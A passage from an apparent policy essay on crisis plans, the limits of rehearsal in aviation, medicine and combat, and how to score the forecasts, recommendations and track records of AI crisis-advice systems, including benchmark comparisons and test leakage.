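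Matching was therefore not the main difficulty. Diamond and Toosi reported in Politico in March 2020 that officials had briefed the Trump administration on the playbook in 2017, but the administration had never formally adopted it. An official told them that it was dated and that later policies had replaced it. That may have been a fair reason to use something else, but it also shows why an entry needs an owner and an expiry date. Without them, a new government does not know whether the document it inherits still applies.

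The Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with 12 states and many federal agencies, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The department's draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and a shortage of protective equipment and ventilators that American factories could not quickly fix. The same problems appeared in the spring of 2020.

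Influenza was an imperfect match for Covid-19, because planners could count on antiviral drugs and a familiar way of making vaccines, while Covid-19 had no proven drug at first. But a shortage of masks matters in either disease. The exercise exposed real weaknesses, and the health department had only a few months to correct them. Unlike Garman, who could fix his problem with a pencil, the department needed factories, contracts and money from Congress.

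It is hard to say how many lives the playbook would have saved. Much of it consists of questions, so it is easy to apply to almost any outbreak but leaves the hardest decisions open. An AI-written playbook could have the same weakness if reviewers remove every specific recommendation that somebody might dispute.

### July 1914: plans that leaders could not change in time

The opposite danger is a plan so detailed that leaders can't depart from it. By 1914 the German general staff had only one current plan for deploying the army in a major war. Most of the troops would attack France through Belgium, while a small force held the east. The staff had stopped updating an alternative that sent the main force against Russia.

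On 1 August 1914, a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II told the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east instead. Moltke recalled in his memoirs that he refused, saying that the deployment had taken a year to prepare and that an improvised one would produce a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. Within hours, the British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the army went west.

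Russia's leaders had a similar problem. They first wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but their generals had no workable plan for that and warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and approved it again the next day.

Historians disagree about how much the plans mattered. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules helped to force the leaders into war. Marc Trachtenberg replied in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that the leaders understood what mobilisation meant and did not simply lose control. Hermann von Staab, a German railway general, later said his department could have sent much of the army east. Trachtenberg's argument is a good reason not to blame the timetables for the war, but the Kaiser's staff still had no other option ready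 when he briefly wanted one.

AI could help with this weakness. Railway officers needed months to revise a deployment by hand, whereas the software in the Air Force's DASH experiments wrote a plan in under a minute. Planners could therefore keep several versions of each entry up to date, including a smaller one and one that leaders can stop halfway. New software would not help if a frigate were already in the wrong ocean, so the red team should also ask which choices remain open an hour after the first order.

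### Comparing the plans

The table compares the plans as they stood when events overtook them:

| Case | How close was the event to the plan? | Did people need a diagnosis to use it? | Could they change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 | A listed alarm, with an unforeseen cause | No | Yes, within days of the simulation |
| Three Mile Island | A leak was a known kind of accident, but the signs were confusing | Yes | Only afterwards, over several years |
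| Pandemic playbook and exercise | Close for the playbook, fairly close for the influenza exercise | Not of the exact virus, but officials had to judge early how serious it was | The text, yes; stockpiles and factories, not in time |
| July 1914 | Close to the war the staff expected, far from the one the Kaiser briefly wanted | Leaders had to judge which countries would fight | Not in the hours available, according to Moltke |

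A close match between plan and crisis was neither sufficient nor always necessary. The pandemic playbook covered the right sort of disease but had little influence, while Garman's list helped with a fault nobody had imagined. Whether a plan requires a diagnosis seems to matter more, as does how long the plan takes to correct once somebody finds a weakness.

Four famous cases can't establish this. Apollo 11 also had a small team, a clear chain of command and a machine that its designers had tested for years, and any of these may explain the success. The table still suggests what to look for in a draft entry for the seized ship. If the blockade is safe only when the admiral is obeying the president, people using the entry need to know whether the admiral is obeying, and they probably won't.

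### Plans that mainly reassure

A plan can also fail because its main purpose was to calm people. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Organisations write them for disasters they have little experience of and cannot really control. The plans persuade the public, regulators and often the planners themselves that the danger is under control. Clarke does not think the planners are usually lying. They often become confident by comparing the disaster to a more familiar event, as when American officials compared evacuating cities before a nuclear attack to evacuating them before a hurricane.

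One of his examples is the oil industry's plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, which described a spill of 200,000 barrels and the equipment that would deal with it. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled roughly 260,000 barrels there. The barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, the first response took more than twelve hours to reach the tanker, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. The planners had anticipated such a spill quite well but had not kept the means to respond to it.

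Clarke's criticism applies more strongly to AI-assisted playbooks, because a language model can produce 300 confidently worded pages in an afternoon. Length and fluency used to show that somebody had at least spent time on a plan, but they no longer do. Giving probabilities to the nearest percent may make a document look more scientific without making it more reliable.

His criticism does not apply to all planning for rare events. Garman's list and the symptom-based reactor procedures also dealt with rare events, but they were tied to what operators could see and do, and they were practised. Officials can look for similar signs in a playbook. A red team that has never caused the planners to drop a response is probably not attacking very hard. If every entry ends in success, the playbook may have been written for readers who wanted comfort.

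Unannounced drills are a more direct test. An inspector picks an entry at random and asks the duty staff to carry out its first hour without moving any forces. For the seized-ship entry, they would have to locate the two frigates, reach the lawyer, open the private channel and confirm that the ministers who approved the entry are still in office. They might discover that one of the frigates has been in dry dock since March.

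## How well rehearsal carries over in aviation, medicine, emergencies and combat

A surprise drill can reveal that a frigate is in dry dock, but not whether drilling helps staff handle a real crisis better. Other fields have measured how people perform in both rehearsals and real events. Student pilots need fewer flying hours after practising in a simulator, and some maternity units injured fewer babies after staff training. But soldiers shoot far worse in battle than in exercises.

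Most of these studies test whether practice improves people's performance on the real task, which matters for ministers and their staff. An AI system usually learns nothing from an exercise unless its developer retrains it, so the relevant question for the system is whether a good exercise score predicts good advice in a crisis. Fewer studies address that question.

### Pilots: flying hours saved per simulator hour

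Aviation researchers measure the benefit of a simulator with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (flying hours needed without the simulator − flying hours needed with it) / simulator hours

A ratio of 1 means that an hour in the simulator saves an hour in the air. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) measured this ratio at the University of Illinois in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*. They randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple simulator, then counted how many hours each student flew a real aircraft before passing the final flight check.

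| Simulator hours | Students who passed | Average flying hours to pass | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the hours added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.4 | | |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Each of the first three simulator hours saved about an hour and three-quarters of flying, while each of the last four saved about ten minutes. A simulator hour cost $16 and a flying hour $22, so a simulator hour had to save about 44 minutes of flying to pay for itself. The saving fell below that between the fourth and fifth hours.

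The averages leave out the 19 students who failed, and the groups were small. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student's skill reached a fixed standard. The savings were similar by that measure, but students varied so much that the savings could be due to chance.

In a 1969 experiment, 11 hours in this type of simulator saved 11 flying hours by the same kind of measure, compared with about 7 in the later experiment. That difference could also be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that attitudes had changed. The simulators were new in 1969 and the instructors liked them, but three years later the machines often broke down and the instructors had lost patience. The flying time saved per simulator hour therefore probably depends on the instructors and the course as well as the simulator.

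When a government trains staff to use crisis-advice AI, the first few exercises might similarly teach most of what exercises can teach. But these ratios do not show whether the student who flew best in the simulator also flew best in the air, which is closer to what a government needs to know about an AI system.

### Births: from training to fewer injuries

Shoulder dystocia is an emergency in which a baby's head is out but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff must free the baby quickly, and a mistake can damage the nerves that control the baby's arm. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury* reports that it occurs in 2 to 3 percent of births worldwide and that the known risk factors predict it poorly. Because staff rarely know in advance which birth will go wrong, shoulder dystocia resembles a sudden crisis more closely than a flying lesson does.

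The best-known study comes from Bristol, England, where Draycott and colleagues compared births before and after the hospital made simulation training compulsory for all maternity staff. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, a review of such training, reports that the share of babies with nerve injuries fell from 9.3 to 2.3 percent among births with shoulder dystocia. The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative reduction is 43 to 89 percent. Staff also used the recommended techniques more often, which makes it more likely that the training caused the improvement. According to the same review, Crofts and colleagues found that more than a year after training, staff still managed the emergency better.

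Draycott and colleagues had no comparison hospital, so something else that changed in those years may have helped. Training can also lead staff to record milder cases as shoulder dystocia, which lowers the injury rate without preventing any injuries. That does not seem to have happened in Bristol, where staff recorded shoulder dystocia in about 2 percent of births in both periods.

Other hospitals have had mixed results. Saylor, Dria and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries*, report that injuries linked to shoulder dystocia fell from 0.45 to 0.18 percent of all deliveries at a Texas hospital after training. The drop was large, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The hospital had also started the training because injuries had risen the year before. If that rise was partly bad luck, injuries would probably have fallen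 anyway. Similarly, a government that improves its exercises just after a badly handled crisis could wrongly credit the exercises when the next crisis goes better.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (Fransen et al., 2017) reports a trial that randomly selected which of 24 Dutch maternity units would send teams for a day of training. The training made no difference to a combined measure of several complications. Injuries from shoulder dystocia were about half as common in the trained units, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

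*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand et al., 2020) tested the Bristol programme in Scottish maternity units. In an earlier Bristol study, the share of babies born in poor condition roughly halved after training, but it did not fall in Scotland. The course's designers had worked in Bristol, and other hospitals may have run it less thoroughly. A wargame may likewise teach less when another ministry runs it from the manual than when its designer runs it.

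The evidence that training helps is strongest for shoulder dystocia, where staff can practise a known set of physical techniques. There is much weaker evidence that emergency training makes a team better at emergencies in general, which is the improvement leaders facing a novel crisis would need.

### Emergency exercises

Hospitals and health departments also rehearse disasters such as train crashes, chemical attacks and epidemics. *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed about 85 studies of such exercises, three-quarters of them from the United States. Participants felt better prepared afterwards and understood their own and their partners' roles better. Organisations most often reported that an exercise had exposed gaps in their plans. Only a few studies followed people into a real emergency, and the reviewers called the published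 evidence on long-term effects "very limited".

Participants' feeling of being prepared after an exercise is poor evidence that they are. In the CIA's Snow Globe game, the AI assistants seemed accurate to players, but nobody had checked whether they were. The gaps an exercise reveals in plans are more useful than participants' impressions, because an organisation can fix a missing telephone number whether or not the exercise made anyone more skilful.

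Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) later reviewed cheaper exercises, such as the Emergo Train System, in which staff move symbols for patients and ambulances around a board. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, they found that these can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. Both give staff practice in communicating, sorting patients by urgency and making decisions under time pressure. Crisis staff could therefore probably learn much of what they need about working with an AI adviser from similar low-cost exercises. But these are again benefits for learning, and an exercise that teaches well may still be a poor test of how the staff or the system will perform.

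### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether a peacetime score predicts performance in a crisis. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first. It also had a pandemic playbook and had just finished the Crimson Contagion exercises, but by the end of 2020 it had reported more Covid-19 deaths than any other country.

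One country is weak evidence, but wider comparisons also suggested that the index predicted outcomes poorly. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' scores and how quickly they detected the disease or how many people died of it. A much larger analysis of 177 countries, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), adjusted for age differences and still found that preparedness scores explained little. Trust in government and in other people was a better guide to infection rates.

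Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. After adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher index scores tended to have lower estimated excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in normal years). Several of the researchers worked for the organisation behind the index, so they had an interest in the result.

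Still, their choice of outcome was reasonable. Countries with good laboratories find more of their Covid-19 deaths, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Both make a well-prepared country look worse than it was. But many poor countries keep incomplete records of deaths, so researchers have to estimate excess deaths with models, and the results depend partly on those models. The index probably predicted something about the pandemic, but much less than a government would want before relying on its rank. The pandemic was also a single event, so we can't tell from it whether the index would predict results for a different disease.

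### Combat: from the rifle range to the battlefield

David Rowland, a British defence analyst, compared soldiers' shooting in exercises with their shooting in real battles. In the 1970s, new laser simulators let troops fight mock battles while analysts recorded who hit whom. According to *David Rowland's Stress of Battle* (2019), a description of his 2006 book, he used historical battles to estimate how much effectiveness each class of weapon lost in real combat.

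The military historian Trevor Dupuy described the work in a 1990 talk, *Military History and Validation of Combat Models*. He said that defenders' rifle fire stopped almost every attack in the laser exercises, whereas most attacks in history had succeeded. Rowland therefore studied more than 100 small-unit battles from the Boer War and the two world wars. He found that troops under real fire performed seven to ten times worse than the exercises implied. Performance had already dropped by a similar amount between the proving ground, where engineers test weapons, and the field exercise.

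Curry's *Ukraine 2022* gives the same account of two tenfold losses, illustrated by an imaginary sniper who hits 95 percent of the time on the range, 9 percent in an exercise and 1 percent in battle. Elsewhere, however, Dupuy writes that rifles and similar weapons were a seventh to a tenth as effective in battle as in theory, which seems to describe the total loss from proving ground to battle. The total could therefore be anywhere from about sevenfold to a hundredfold.

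Salt (2016), in *Small Arms, Small Data*, used other evidence to support Rowland's finding that people shoot much worse in combat than on the range. He could find only 83 usable figures on shooting accuracy, from 19 sources, and only 22 of them came from combat. Morrison and Vila (1998) concluded that police marksmanship tests are a poor guide to how officers shoot in real encounters.

Analysts could correct field exercise results for a loss of performance in battle that was the same for everyone. If every unit shot eight times worse in battle, the best unit in the exercise would still be the best in battle. Dupuy therefore went too far in thinking Rowland had shown that field exercises are useless for validation. But in an abstract included in Gory (2000), *Third Special Conference on Historical Data Analysis (SCOHDA III)*, Rowland reports that the loss differed between national or cultural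 groups. Suppose one unit scores 80 hits in an exercise and loses a factor of ten in battle, while another scores 60 and loses a factor of seven. The first would score 8 hits in battle and the second about 8.6, so the exercise would have picked the wrong unit.

Correcting for human factors can still make combat models more accurate. Another abstract in the same collection describes SIMBAT, a British computer model of ground combat. Earlier such models had predicted far more casualties than real battles produced. When analysts included human factors, the predicted casualties came close to the historical ones.

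Analysts sometimes reject historical evidence that contradicts their model. Dupuy describes how analysts at NATO's military headquarters in the early 1960s tested a model called ATLAS on the German invasion of Western Europe in May 1940. In the model, the Allies advanced to the Rhine. After the analysts adjusted it, the Allies reached Berlin. The analysts concluded that the historical example was worthless because weapons had changed so much since then. Organisers who have spent a year building a wargame for an AI adviser may be tempted to dismiss a real crisis in the same way if its outcome differs from the wargame's.

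### What stress does to a system that feels none

An AI system does not fear death or tire, so part of the loss Rowland measured would not apply to it. The size of that part depends on why soldiers miss, and Salt's data contain some clues.

In one trial Salt used, physical stress increased shooters' aiming errors by 29 percent, far less than the tenfold loss in battle. The shooters had run beforehand but were not under fire, so fear may explain much of the rest. But soldiers in battle also often cannot see their target. Salt calculated that misjudging an enemy's position by about three metres either way would produce errors much like those in the combat data. He still thought that psychological stress explained most of the extra inaccuracy at close range, partly because the inaccuracy also appears in police shootings and anti-tank fire, where dense vegetation is not the cause.

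A crisis-advice AI that is unaffected by stress can still give bad advice if it does not know the rival's aims. In an exercise, the organisers know those aims and can make sure that the reports contain enough clues to work them out. In a real crisis, nobody can make sure of this, and some reports will be late, mistaken or deliberately false.

Stress also affects the people who use the system. *The fog of war* tested officers from the Rangers, an elite US Army unit, during exercises designed to simulate combat stress. The officers had an average of nine years' service, but their mood and performance on mental tasks still got worse. Tired staff may leave out a fact when they write the prompt, or misread a condition in the answer.

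A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose advice helps in a crisis only if the reports are accurate, the AI system's recommendation is sound and staff apply it correctly, and suppose failures in these three steps are independent. If each step goes right 95 percent of the time in exercises, all three go right 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Now suppose that in a real crisis the reports are accurate only 70 percent of the time and staff apply the advice correctly only 80 percent of the time. The system's recommendations are still sound 95 percent of the time, but all three steps go right only 53 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8).

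Organisers can reproduce some of these conditions in an exercise, but not the knowledge that a mistake could kill 22 sailors. They can start at three in the morning with staff who have already worked a full day, and replace some accurate reports with old or contradictory ones. They should also run the same exercise with rested staff and accurate reports, because comparing the results would show which part of the arrangement is most fragile.

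### Why crises between states are harder to rehearse

When a pilot lands a light aircraft or a midwife frees a baby's stuck shoulder during birth, the physical problem is much the same as in previous cases, instructors agree on the technique, and everyone soon knows whether it worked. None of this is true of a decision to send frigates in a crisis, because the rival can adapt and even ministers on the same side may disagree about whether the plan worked.

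Serious crises are also too rare for the kind of study that Draycott and colleagues did. A hospital with 5,000 births a year can expect about 100 cases of shoulder dystocia. Suppose a government faces three serious crises a year, and better rehearsal would cut its failure rate from 40 to 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large an improvement, researchers would need about 80 crises before the change and 80 after it. That many crises would take more than 50 years to occur.

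Researchers could study whether wargames teach people anything, but they rarely have. Wong and Heath (2021) write in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?* that there is "little to no empirical research" showing that wargames improve learning, creative thinking or problem solving. Both are experienced wargamers, so they have no obvious motive to understate the evidence. They point out that the fields with the best methods for answering the question, such as educational and experimental psychology, are largely absent from wargaming.

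Wargames may still work despite the lack of studies, and Green's role-players forecast real decisions better than people who had not acted them out. But forecasting a decision is different from learning to make a better one. Wong and Heath also warn of negative learning, in which players come away with false beliefs. Games can reinforce conventional wisdom and wrong assumptions about an adversary, or encourage players to overlook supplies and allies. If an umpire repeatedly lets the blockade succeed, ministers may conclude that this rival always backs down, and the AI system's 80 percent forecast will seem cautious to them.

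Testing whether officials learn from wargames would be much quicker than waiting for 160 crises. A ministry could take 100 new officials, give half of them a day of wargames with the AI system and the other half a day of briefings on the same material, then put everyone through an unfamiliar crisis exercise written by outsiders. Graders who did not know which training each official had received would count how many errors planted in the system's advice each one caught. This would show whether the games taught officials to spot such errors in another exercise, but not whether they would spot them in a real crisis.

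For routine tasks, a government can compare drills directly with real incidents, because small incidents happen often. Staff could record how long it takes in both to confirm a ship's position, reach a government lawyer or get an answer from a frigate. If confirming a position takes 12 minutes in drills and 40 in real incidents, they should allow 40 minutes of their three hours for it.

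## Track records, and what officials make of them

Staff who time real incidents can also record the AI system's advice on each one and score it once the outcome is known. AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, so vendors will soon have impressive records to show ministers. Those records will mostly cover forecasts, because recommendations are much harder to score.

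### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

If the system gives the ship's release an 80 percent chance and the rival releases it, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the rival keeps the ship, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

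Over many forecasts, forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by giving their honest estimates. Suppose rivals release the ship in 80 percent of such cases. A forecaster who says 80 percent every time will average 0.16, while one who always says 100 percent and one who always says 60 percent will each average 0.20.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, so that events given an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time, and still be of little use. If a coastguard releases 80 percent of the trawlers it detains, a system that always answers 80 percent doesn't help officials tell which ones will be released. A better system might give half the trawlers a 95 percent chance and the other half 65 percent, with each group released at the predicted rate. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of its forecasts, would be about 0.14 instead of 0.16 (lower is better). Liptay, Schwarz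 and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, found this pattern among four AI forecasters, where the one based on Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated but had the worst Brier score.

The Brier score also misses some large errors. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of estimates of later cases. The epidemics then shrank after a public-health intervention. More capable models did worse because they projected the growth further, which made their high estimates much too high. When growth was steady instead of accelerating, more capable models did better. In a related test on a strategy game, more capable models also gave worse long-range estimates but scored better on yes-or-no questions.

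In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Crises can also grow quickly and then stop growing. If a rival has 3 ships in a strait at noon, 6 at one o'clock and 12 at two, record-keepers should ask for a range for the number of ships that evening as well as the chance of more than 20.

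### Forecasts about options that ministers may reject

The system's 80 percent forecast is conditional on the frigates blocking the harbour, so staff can never score it if ministers send a protest instead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore separates accuracy about the action taken from accuracy about the actions not taken.

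This can hide errors whenever ministers act on the forecasts. Suppose a helicopter raid has a 90 percent chance of success, but the system forecasts 20 percent. Ministers will never order the raid, so the error won't appear in the record.

The forecasts that staff can score may also mislead. Governments tend to send frigates when they already expect the rival to give way, so releases could often follow blockades even if blockades achieved nothing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point about elections. A bad economy can help the opposition win, so a bad economy after its victory does not show that the victory caused it.

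Choosing at random would remove both problems, though no minister would do it for a decision as serious as a raid. When officials have no reason to prefer one of two routine steps, such as contacting the rival's embassy or its coastguard first about a trawler, they could toss a coin and score the forecasts for the step they take.

Simulation lets researchers score every option. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. They stop a game at turn 60, give AI models a written report on it and ask what will happen later. Then they copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play both versions on. Because both versions produce an outcome, they can score the models' "what if" forecasts as well as their ordinary ones.

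Models that did well on the game's ordinary yes-or-no questions also tended to forecast real events well, but the correlation across 30 models was only 0.43. Lee and colleagues warn that the computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt, and a navy that has just seized a ship is one such opponent.

There is little evidence on how well AI systems make conditional forecasts about the real world. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, tested this around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the best human forecasters were still better at these questions.

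### Scoring a recommendation

A recommendation combines several conditional forecasts with a judgement about what matters, and good advice can still end badly. Suppose the blockade would work 80 percent of the time and the raid 60 percent, independently. In 12 percent of crises (0.2 × 0.6), the blockade would fail and the raid would work. A real scorer sees only the result of the option chosen, but even a scorer who knew both results would mark the better advice as worse in those cases.

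Counting how often advice succeeds when leaders follow it doesn't solve this either. Leaders are more likely to follow advice that agrees with their own opinion, and people and machines probably agree more often in easy cases. The success rate would then overstate the system's skill.

It helps to separate the forecasts from the values. Suppose the system gives the blockade an 80 percent chance of getting the ship back and a 5 percent chance of shooting, and gives a protest 50 percent and 1 percent. The blockade adds 30 points to the chance of release and 4 points to the chance of shooting, so a minister should prefer the protest if shooting would be more than 7.5 times as bad as losing the ship (30 / 4). No track record can show how much worse shooting would be. Ministers can decide that, and staff can score the forecasts for whichever option they choose.

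Graders can still judge whole recommendations in exercises, where organisers can play out more than one option. The number of exercises then limits how much graders can learn.

### Telling a 90 percent adviser from an 80 percent one

A clean run of exercises puts a limit on one system's failure rate, but a government choosing between two advisers needs to know which is better. Suppose one adviser succeeds in 90 percent of exercises and the other in 80 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of exercises each adviser needs is roughly:

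n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The middle part measures how much luck affects each adviser's results, and the denominator is the squared difference between their success rates. Telling an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time from one that is right 90 percent of the time would take about 430 cases for each.

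Organisers need 200 exercises per adviser if the exercises are independent, but about 600 if they write them in families of five similar scenarios with a correlation of 0.5 within each family.

They can save some of this work by giving both advisers the same exercises, because the ones that both pass or both fail add little to the comparison. If only the better adviser succeeds in 12 percent of the exercises and only the worse one succeeds in 2 percent, about 110 shared exercises would be enough. Replaying the same scenario is easy with two AI systems but harder with human staff, who remember how it went last time.

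Forecasting records grow much faster than records of advice. Liptay and colleagues put 1,417 questions to each of several systems, which let them detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. A system can therefore have an excellent forecasting record long before anyone knows whether its recommendations are better than the staff's.

### AI systems against skilled human forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has tested AI systems against its professional human forecasters since 2024. Wilson (2026) reports the latest round in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. The table shows how many points per question a team of professionals led a team of AI systems by. The AI team had ten systems in the latest rounds.

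| Round | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals are still ahead of every AI system, down from nine in spring.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Several AI systems now score about as well as superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record at forecasting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with the AI forecasts requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is fair, and the Forecasting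 Research Institute lists it among its own caveats. It doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same season.

Another objection concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price. By August, no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore do well by staying close to it, but nobody will have opened a market on the seized ship in the first three hours, so it would have no price to follow.

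The questions also differ in subject and speed from those that arise in a fast crisis. Typical Metaculus questions from spring 2026 asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Geopolitics was one of 17 categories. ForecastBench takes many of its questions from economic data, share prices, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflict. About 155 (11 percent) of the 1,417 questions that Liptay and colleagues used concerned international security and diplomacy, and these allowed weeks for the answer to emerge. None of the three tests has a category for crises that unfold within hours.

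The systems that Liptay and colleagues tested would be fast enough, taking five or six minutes per question. Averaging the forecasts of four systems was more accurate than using the best one alone, and staff could run and average all four many times in three hours.

Human experts examined 130 of the worst forecasts by the best single system and found serious errors of reasoning in 24. The kind of error is more worrying, because many involved misjudging what leaders wanted or whether they would do as they said, and predicting whether the rival's navy will give way to two frigates requires the same judgments. When a Nigerian university union's president said that after a two-week strike there would be "no going back", the system gave a further long strike a 72 percent chance. It treated a bargaining threat as a commitment, although the union had said at the same press conference that it would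 meet to decide. A stronger forecasting system gave 30 percent, and the strike did not happen.

### Whose record it is

A record belongs to one model with one set of instructions and sources. Liptay and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company FutureSearch, measured how much each part matters:

| What changed | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro replaced by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.138 | 0.129 |
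| Gemini 3.1 Pro given detailed forecasting instructions instead of a simple prompt | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 given ready-made research instead of doing its own | 0.131 | 0.153 |

Changing the instructions mattered at least as much as moving to the new version, and changing the sources mattered more than either. If a ministry buys a system with a good track record and connects it to its own secret reports, the resulting system strictly speaking has no track record.

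A newer version of a model doesn't always score higher. Metaculus gives dozens of models the same prompt, and in spring 2026 GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points while GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6. The difference could be luck, but it gives no reason to assume that a new version will match or improve on its predecessor's record.

Developers release new versions within weeks, often before the previous version has built up a track record. A system does not appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard until 50 days after submission, although early results on some questions are ready after about ten days. A government can deal with this in three ways.

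**The ministry could freeze a version** and keep using the model that has the track record. The record stays valid, at least for the kinds of cases it covers, but the ministry gives up the gains from newer models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year. The frozen model would also have no information about recent events except what staff supplied. The vendor might stop supporting it, so the contract would have to let the government run its own copy.

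Staff keep every exercise and old forecasting question, with the documents available at the time, and give them all to each new version of the AI. Software can run them all in days. Forecasts can be checked against known answers, but somebody has to grade the new recommendations, which takes longer. Staff should look for exercises that the old version passed and the new one fails, because two versions with the same average score can fail different exercises.

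**The ministry can give the old version's record less weight.** Suppose the old version passed 190 of 200 exercises and the ministry counts each as a fifth of an exercise, which makes 38 out of 40. If the new version then passes 16 out of 20, the combined record is 54 out of 60, or 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for the new results alone and 94 percent if the old ones counted in full. The weight of a fifth may start as a guess, but after five or six upgrades staff can base it on how well each version's record predicted the next one's.

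A ministry would probably do best to combine these. It could keep the old version in service until the new one has gone through the archive and a few dozen fresh exercises, and use the discounted record only when it has to switch early, for example after finding a security flaw.

### When exercises leak

The archive is useful only while its answers are absent from models' training data. If the organisers publish an account of a wargame in which the umpire rewarded a blockade, a later model may be trained on that account and recommend a blockade for that reason.

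This already affects forecasting tests. Liptay and colleagues wrote their questions in October 2025, but Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of what happened after the questions were written. A model can also benefit without having seen an answer. FutureSearch notes that Claude Opus 5 was trained closer to the dates of some old questions than other models were, so it had more information about the surrounding news and could search more precisely. Web searches can also leak answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, one of which relied on questions whose answers were already known. The paper reports leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. Its live test avoided the problem but had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's.

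Organisers can test whether old exercises have leaked into a model's training data by writing a matching exercise for each, equally difficult but with a different story. Suppose a new version of the model passes 92 percent of the old exercises and 80 percent of the matching ones. With about 130 of each, the gap is unlikely to be luck. The old exercises might still be easier, so organisers should also test a model trained before those exercises were published. If that model does equally well on both sets, a leak is the likely cause of the gap.

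Keeping the exercises secret prevents most of this, if the ministry runs them on its own computers. If it sends them to a vendor's servers, it has to trust the vendor not to train on them. Secrecy also keeps outside experts from checking the grades, so a ministry could publish a few exercises as examples and stop using them for scoring.

### What British officials wanted to know

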